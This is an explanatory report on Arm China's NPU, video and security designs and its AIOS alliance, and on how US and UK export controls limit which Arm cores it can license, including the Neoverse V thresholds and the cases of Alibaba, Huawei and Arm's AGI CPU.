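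Zhouyi competes with Ethos less than Arm's warning to investors might suggest. James McNiven, a vice-president at Arm, told 雷峰网 that Arm mostly leaves NPU innovation in mobile devices to its partners and offers Ethos for internet-of-things devices such as cameras and sensors. So Arm China can offer a Zhouyi NPU alongside an Arm CPU in phones and other larger devices without displacing an Arm product.

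Arm's processors still compete to some extent with Arm China's NPUs. Arm has been adding AI features to its CPUs and graphics processors, and Lu put the AI speed of a group of its new phone CPUs at 5 to 6 trillion operations per second, close to that of the smallest X3. A chipmaker that needs only a little AI might decide that the CPU is enough and skip the NPU, and Arm China would then lose a licence for one of its own designs.

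### The Star 300 and Star 100e platforms

Arm China also combines designs into prototype platforms, which let customers test a combination before paying to develop a chip. The Star 300, from July 2026, combines the STAR-MC2 CPU with an Ethos-U55 NPU. At the demonstration in Shanghai, the CPU could track one face in a video on its own and five or six with the NPU.

The smaller Star 100e followed in November, with the STAR-MC3 CPU and the same NPU. According to 凤凰网, Arm China's tests found that adding the NPU made the system 95 times as fast at detecting spoken keywords, more than 132 times as fast at recognising objects and more than 340 times as fast at turning speech into text. The comparison favours the NPU because few companies would use such a small CPU alone for speech recognition, and customers would learn more from a comparison with a rival's NPU.

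The Star 100e runs on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate a design before manufacturing. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but a finished chip could differ in speed and power consumption. Arm China plans a more powerful Star platform for 2027, according to IT之家's *安谋科技发布基于 Arm Cortex-M42 CPU 的“星辰 100e”AIoT 原型平台* (2026).

Both platforms carry Arm China's brand name but use an Arm NPU instead of a Zhouyi. Their CPUs also come from Arm's product range. Arm China therefore contributed mainly its share of the CPU design and the work of combining the parts. The platforms also show that Arm China still promotes Arm's NPUs where they suit the customer, despite having its own.

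Arm or Arm China supplied all the performance figures here for the Star and Zhouyi designs. Outsiders will be better able to check the X3's figures once they can buy a chip that contains it. They could then run the same AI model on that chip and a rival's and compare speed, power consumption and accuracy.

### Video, security and the AIOS alliance

Linglong video processors compress video for storage or transmission and decompress it for viewing. The Emei series, which Arm China released in 2026, uses a small amount of AI to adjust the compression to the picture's content. Its successor, Wudang, can encode 8K video at 30 frames per second. 钛媒体 reported that Wudang takes up 40% less silicon, but e-works described the 40% as a combined gain in power, performance and area, which could mean a much smaller saving in silicon.

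Arm China expects AI systems, such as those in security cameras and robots, to become the main users of video. Ordinary compression removes details that people are unlikely to notice, but an AI system may need some of them to recognise an object. Arm China is therefore developing a method that trains the compression together with the AI that will use the video. The company says the method improves encoding quality by more than 10% for tracking objects and recognising actions.

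The Shanhai security designs protect a device's secret keys and help check that its software is genuine when it starts.

In July 2026 Arm China also launched AIOS, an alliance to build open-source operating software for AI devices. The software has three main parts. One runs AI models and selects whether they run on the device or in the cloud, another lets an AI agent plan a task and use tools, and the third handles sound, images and other data. The alliance also intends to share AI models, prototypes and design documents.

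Its first members included the chipmakers Unisoc and Rockchip and the AI company ModelBest. e-works reported more than 20 partners in total. Such software could help Arm China sell NPUs, because developers otherwise have to adapt their programs to each company's NPU separately. A chip analyst told 钛媒体 that it would also give Arm China some influence over finished devices, while companies that only license designs usually have little. But joining an alliance requires little of a company, and AIOS was still at an early stage in July.

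## What do US and UK export controls stop Arm China from licensing?

Export controls mainly keep Arm China from licensing Neoverse V, Arm's fastest server CPUs, which need both US and UK export licences to go to China. The controls can also block sales to particular companies or for particular purposes, such as weapons. Chinese companies can still license many other Arm designs, including cores for phones, cameras and microcontrollers.

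### Why a British design can need an American licence

Arm is based in Cambridge, so British law covers what it sends abroad. According to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls* (2023), the rules cover technology as well as goods, and technology includes data, information and technical assistance. Arm therefore exports a design when it sends the files to Arm China. Exporting a controlled item without the right licence is a crime.

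American law covers more than British law. It applies to technology from the United States wherever it goes next, to foreign products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value (usually a quarter for China), and to some foreign products made directly with American technology. Arm has many staff and assets in the United States, so a core that its engineers in Texas helped design may need an American licence as well as a British one. The American share varies by design, which later mattered a great deal for Huawei.

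Arm China's majority Chinese ownership does not change how the export controls apply, because they depend on what the design is, where it is going and who will use it. Export licences usually name the final user, so a licence for one customer would not by itself let Arm China pass the same core to another.

### Thresholds, company lists and end-use rules

A design can need a licence for three separate reasons.

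| Kind of control | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | How fast the design or chip is | Neoverse V |
| List of companies | Who the customer is | Huawei, since 2019 |
| End-use rule | What the customer will do with it | Weapons or supercomputers |

A small core for a doorbell camera is too slow to reach any performance threshold. Arm might still need an American licence to supply it to a company on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need permission to receive American technology. The UK government's *Consolidated list of strategic military and dual-use items that require export authorisation* comes with a warning that unlisted items may also need a licence if there are concerns about their use in weapons. Global Sanctions' *Overview of UK Export Controls* adds that an exporter must apply for a licence if it has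 concerns about the user, or if someone has told it of such concerns.

The US rule of October 2022 controlled exports of advanced chips and the computers that contain them, restricted supplies for supercomputers and changed the Entity List. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the part on advanced chips.

Export controls based on company lists and end use also affect Arm China. Arm told investors in 2025 that these controls had already limited or prevented business, both directly and through Arm China, with certain Chinese customers, which it did not name.

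### The threshold for Neoverse V

The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) covers processor cores in entry 3E002, which controls the technology for developing or producing them. The entry applies to cores that work on at least 32 bits at a time and pass any one of three tests:

- more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle
- more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-and-add results per cycle
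- a special unit that does more than two calculations at once on long lists of floating-point numbers

Floating-point numbers can represent very large and very small quantities. Scientists use the 64-bit kind to simulate things such as weather or nuclear explosions. A clock cycle is one tick of the processor's clock.

A 128-bit arithmetic unit holds two 64-bit numbers, so it can produce two results per cycle. In the 64-bit test, a core with two such units produces four results per cycle, which is exactly the limit, and a core with four units produces eight. The table applies this test to some of Arm's server cores. The V3 figures come from Arm's manual, as a reader quoted it in a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China*.

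| Core | Arithmetic units | 64-bit results per cycle | More than four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoverse N2 | 2 × 128 bits | 4 | No |
| Neoverse V1 | 2 × 256 bits | 8 | Yes |
| Neoverse V2 | 4 × 128 bits | 8 | Yes |
| Neoverse V3, wide version | 4 × 128 bits | 8 | Yes |
| Neoverse V3, narrow version | 2 × 128 bits | 4 | No |

The count treats a combined multiplication and addition as one result. If regulators counted it as two, the N2 would be over the limit too. The narrow V3 seems to be under the limit, but Arm says the entire V series meets or exceeds the thresholds. This may be because the files for the narrow version would also let a customer build the wide one.

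This count can't be the whole explanation. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip from 2025, contains Arm's Cortex-X925, which has six 128-bit units and should therefore be far over the limit. The UK entry exempts technology for "multimedia extensions", and the arithmetic units in phone cores may qualify, or Arm may have obtained a licence. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed, so the table shows how the rule works but isn't a reliable way to predict which cores need a licence.

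The UK list attributes entry 3E002 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods but make their own licensing decisions. China is not a member. The US list has an entry with the same number, which American officials updated to follow Wassenaar (Federal Register, 2016). The two countries' thresholds for cores should therefore be close or identical.

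A separate UK entry, 3E505, covers technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, which factories use in their newest processes. A core's logical design does not depend on the transistor type, but Arm also sells some designs as finished layouts for a particular factory process. A layout for one of the newest processes might need a licence even if the core was slow.

### The refusal to supply Alibaba

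In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Neoverse V designs to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company whose subsidiary T-Head designs processors for its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* relayed the report, which attributed the refusal to US and UK export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

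According to the Financial Times, Arm had concluded that the two governments would not approve the exports. Arm based its decision on what it expected officials to do, not necessarily on a formal rejection, but the result for Alibaba was much the same.

Arm's later account of the export licensing process helps explain why it might choose not to apply. Governments set no deadline for a reply, and Arm calls the process "challenging and unpredictable". A chipmaker has to choose its core near the start of a project, and can't easily keep its engineers waiting for a decision that may take months and could be a refusal.

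### How Arm treated Huawei

In May 2019, the US put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named customers regardless of how fast a chip design is. Within days, the BBC reported that Arm had told its staff to stop working with Huawei because Arm's designs contained US technology. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, relied on Arm technology for nearly all its processors.

That October, after a legal review, Arm changed its position and said that its Armv8 architecture and the next generation were of British origin, so it could keep supplying them to HiSilicon. In 2021 it said that the next generation, Armv9, was not subject to US export regulations. Some Arm products could still be restricted, because an individual core can contain more American work than the architecture does.

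Huawei also had an architecture licence, so it could design its own cores, and it used them in its Kunpeng 920 server chip from 2019. But it relied on other companies to make its chips. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a US licence, and Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its best ones. These rules did far more damage to Huawei's chip business than Arm's brief suspension.

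### Have the controls made much difference?

Arm says it has met Chinese demand with cores that fall below the thresholds but "still present a compelling solution", and that the lost sales have not had a material effect on its business. Arm repeated both claims in its annual report for the year to March 2026.

T-Head's experience partly supports Arm. Its Yitian 710 server chip, from 2021, uses the Neoverse N2, and researchers reported in an IEEE journal in March 2024 that it was the fastest Arm-based CPU then available for cloud servers. A chipmaker can compensate for slower cores by fitting more of them, making them on a better process or connecting them to faster memory. Many cloud programs also do little 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a limit on it has little effect on them.

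But the claim that the loss is not "material" is about Arm's finances, and the loss could still be serious for a Chinese chipmaker. Alibaba reportedly wanted the V series even though it already had a good chip based on the N2, which suggests that it did not consider the N2 equivalent. Huawei and Phytium, another Chinese server chipmaker, design their own Arm-compatible cores, so limits on Neoverse affect them less, though both are on the US Entity List.

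Arm told shareholders in 2026 that its data-centre royalties had more than doubled in a year. If servers become a much larger part of its business, being unable to license its best server cores in China will cost it more.

### Why Arm can sell a chip whose cores it can't license

Arm's own server processor, the AGI CPU, contains up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores. Chinese chipmakers can't license the V3 without government permission, but Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in March 2026 that the finished chip was eligible for sale in China (Ma, 2026, *UK chip giant Arm to sell its first in-house chip in China*).

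Finished chips fall under different performance rules from core designs because a design is more useful to the company that receives it and harder for governments to control. A company with the design files can study them, build the core into many chips of its own and perhaps learn to design a better one, whereas it can do little more than use a finished chip. Governments can also stop chip deliveries at any time, but they can't take back a design. Tom's Hardware reported that the AGI CPU complies with the rules for chips.

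A rough calculation supports this. If each V3 core has four 128-bit units and runs at 3.2 GHz, the whole chip can perform about 7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, now counting a multiplication and an addition separately. Under the American rule of October 2023, a chip's score was its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The AGI CPU therefore scores about 445 (6.96 × 64). The rule's main limit was 4,800, with lower limits for some chips with high performance for their area. The score might be higher for shorter numbers, but it would have to be more than ten times as high to reach the main limit.

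End-use rules still apply. US rules define a supercomputer partly as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second. Supermicro, an American server maker, has worked with Arm on a cabinet that holds 336 of the chips, which could together perform about 2.3 quadrillion. About 43 full cabinets would reach the threshold, so Arm could sell a few to a cloud company but still need a licence to supply a large scientific centre.

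### Chinese buyers of the AGI CPU

*Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, named ByteDance as a customer. Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户* (2026) reports that Volcengine had begun offering customers "sandboxes" based on the chip before Arm announced the Lenovo and Volcengine deals in September. Sandboxes are isolated spaces where AI agents can run programs safely. Arm did not disclose the deals' terms or a timetable.

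Lenovo's part is harder to interpret because Lenovo also makes servers for other companies. When it launched the chip in March, Arm (2026) listed Lenovo among the manufacturers already taking orders for AGI CPU systems. Some of the chips Lenovo buys may therefore end up in data centres outside China.

Buyers of Arm's AGI CPUs need no sublicence from Arm China, but the sales may not bypass it completely. It is unclear whether Arm China gets a commission or helps to support the buyers. Arm has warned that licensing outside the IPLA could harm its relationship with Arm China. That warning does not strictly cover chip sales, but Arm China might well object to them for the same reason. A cloud company that buys AGI CPUs has less need to design its own Arm-based server chip, which would have brought Arm China a licence fee and royalties.

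The sales are also relevant to Arm's claim that its slower cores are good enough. ByteDance could have commissioned a chip based on a core below the threshold, but it bought one with V3 cores. It may have wanted their speed, or just a chip it could install without spending years on a design.

### Rule changes in 2026

In June 2026, the UK merged two general export licences, which let companies export certain goods without applying each time, and extended them to places such as South Korea and Singapore, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). China was not added, and the lists of controlled items did not change, so the reform did not make Neoverse V any easier to license there.

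In the United States, the main question for Arm is whether officials will restrict CPUs for AI as they have restricted Nvidia's AI chips. Haas told Reuters in June that this would be nearly impossible because no clear speed or memory limit would cover AI CPUs without also covering ordinary ones. "They would have to limit everything," he said. Haas has an obvious interest in discouraging such a rule, but the difficulty is real, since the same server CPU can run a shop's website or an AI agent. Officials could still ban CPUs broadly or add more companies to export control lists.

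There is no sign of a restriction aimed at Arm China itself. Arm's revenue from Arm China was still growing in the year to March 2026, which would be unlikely if either government had cut Arm China off. A US rule in force since January 2025 limits American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain advanced chips. Arm said the rule had not affected Arm so far but might affect Arm China in future. The rule could make it harder for Arm China to raise money but would not stop it from licensing designs.

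The controls on transfers from Arm do not stop Arm China from licensing its Zhouyi AI processors within China, because its own engineers design them there. The rules on factories could still matter when a customer wants a foreign company to make a chip that contains a Zhouyi processor.

### Does the joint venture make China's supply more secure?

Chinese customers have some protection in a commercial dispute because they deal with a Chinese company that already holds many of Arm's designs. If Arm wanted to cut off a customer for its own reasons, it would have to go through Arm China and probably Chinese courts. Customers could keep dealing with Arm China throughout the dispute over Allen Wu.

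The arrangement offers much less protection against an export ban. Arm still develops nearly all the CPU cores that Arm China licenses, and it has to obey British and American law whoever owns its distributor. Arm China can't easily replace those cores with its own, because the IPLA prohibits it from developing microprocessor cores. The venture therefore makes access to the designs already in China more secure, but the British and American governments can still block the supply of new ones.

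### What customers would keep if supply stopped

The effect of a ban would depend on what each customer already had.

| What the customer has | What it could probably still do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A finished core, with the files delivered | Make chips with it, if the contract allows | Corrections, support and newer cores |
| A licence, but no files yet | Very little | The design itself |
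| An architecture licence | Design new cores for the versions it covers | Later versions of the architecture |
| AGI CPUs bought from Arm | Run them for their working life | More chips and spare parts |

The middle column is a guess because the contracts are mostly secret. A licence may expire, cover only one product or allow Arm to end it in certain circumstances. British rules treat assistance as a form of technology, so a ban could also stop Arm from giving technical help, such as explaining a fault in a core that a customer already has.

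A ban would do its damage slowly. Arm says its products generally take five years or more to go from first design to use in a new device, so many chips on sale in the year after a ban would contain cores that customers had received long before. Chinese phone and server makers would then fall further behind with each new generation. A ban that also covered chip factories would hurt much sooner, as it did at Huawei.

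### RISC-V and in-house designs

RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use without paying. A Swiss-based association maintains it and publishes the specification. British and American controls generally exempt published information, so neither government can easily keep RISC-V from China.

Only the RISC-V specification is free, and a fast RISC-V core is about as difficult to design as a fast Arm core. Buying one from an American or British company may not avoid the export controls, because entry 3E002 applies to any core over the threshold, whatever its instruction set. To avoid the controls, China therefore needs RISC-V cores that are designed in China or published openly.

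Chinese developers have made progress with RISC-V. T-Head introduced its first RISC-V processor, the XuanTie 910, in 2019 and had launched eight by March 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, which publishes the design of a fast RISC-V core for anyone to use. But T-Head chose Arm for the Yitian 710, which it designed for Alibaba's own servers in 2021, although it had already been working on RISC-V for several years.

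Software is a large part of the reason. Programs built for Arm do not run directly on RISC-V, so developers have to rebuild and test them, and some depend on tools or libraries that work better on Arm. Huawei avoids most of this work by designing its own cores for the Arm instruction set, but this requires an architecture licence and a large, experienced team. Loongson, another Chinese chipmaker, created its own instruction set, LoongArch, so it does not depend on Arm but has even more software to adapt.

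Switching to RISC-V is easiest for small devices. A washing machine maker usually controls all the software on its microcontroller and can rebuild it for RISC-V when designing the next model. A phone maker also needs other companies' apps to work, and a cloud company needs its customers' programs to run.
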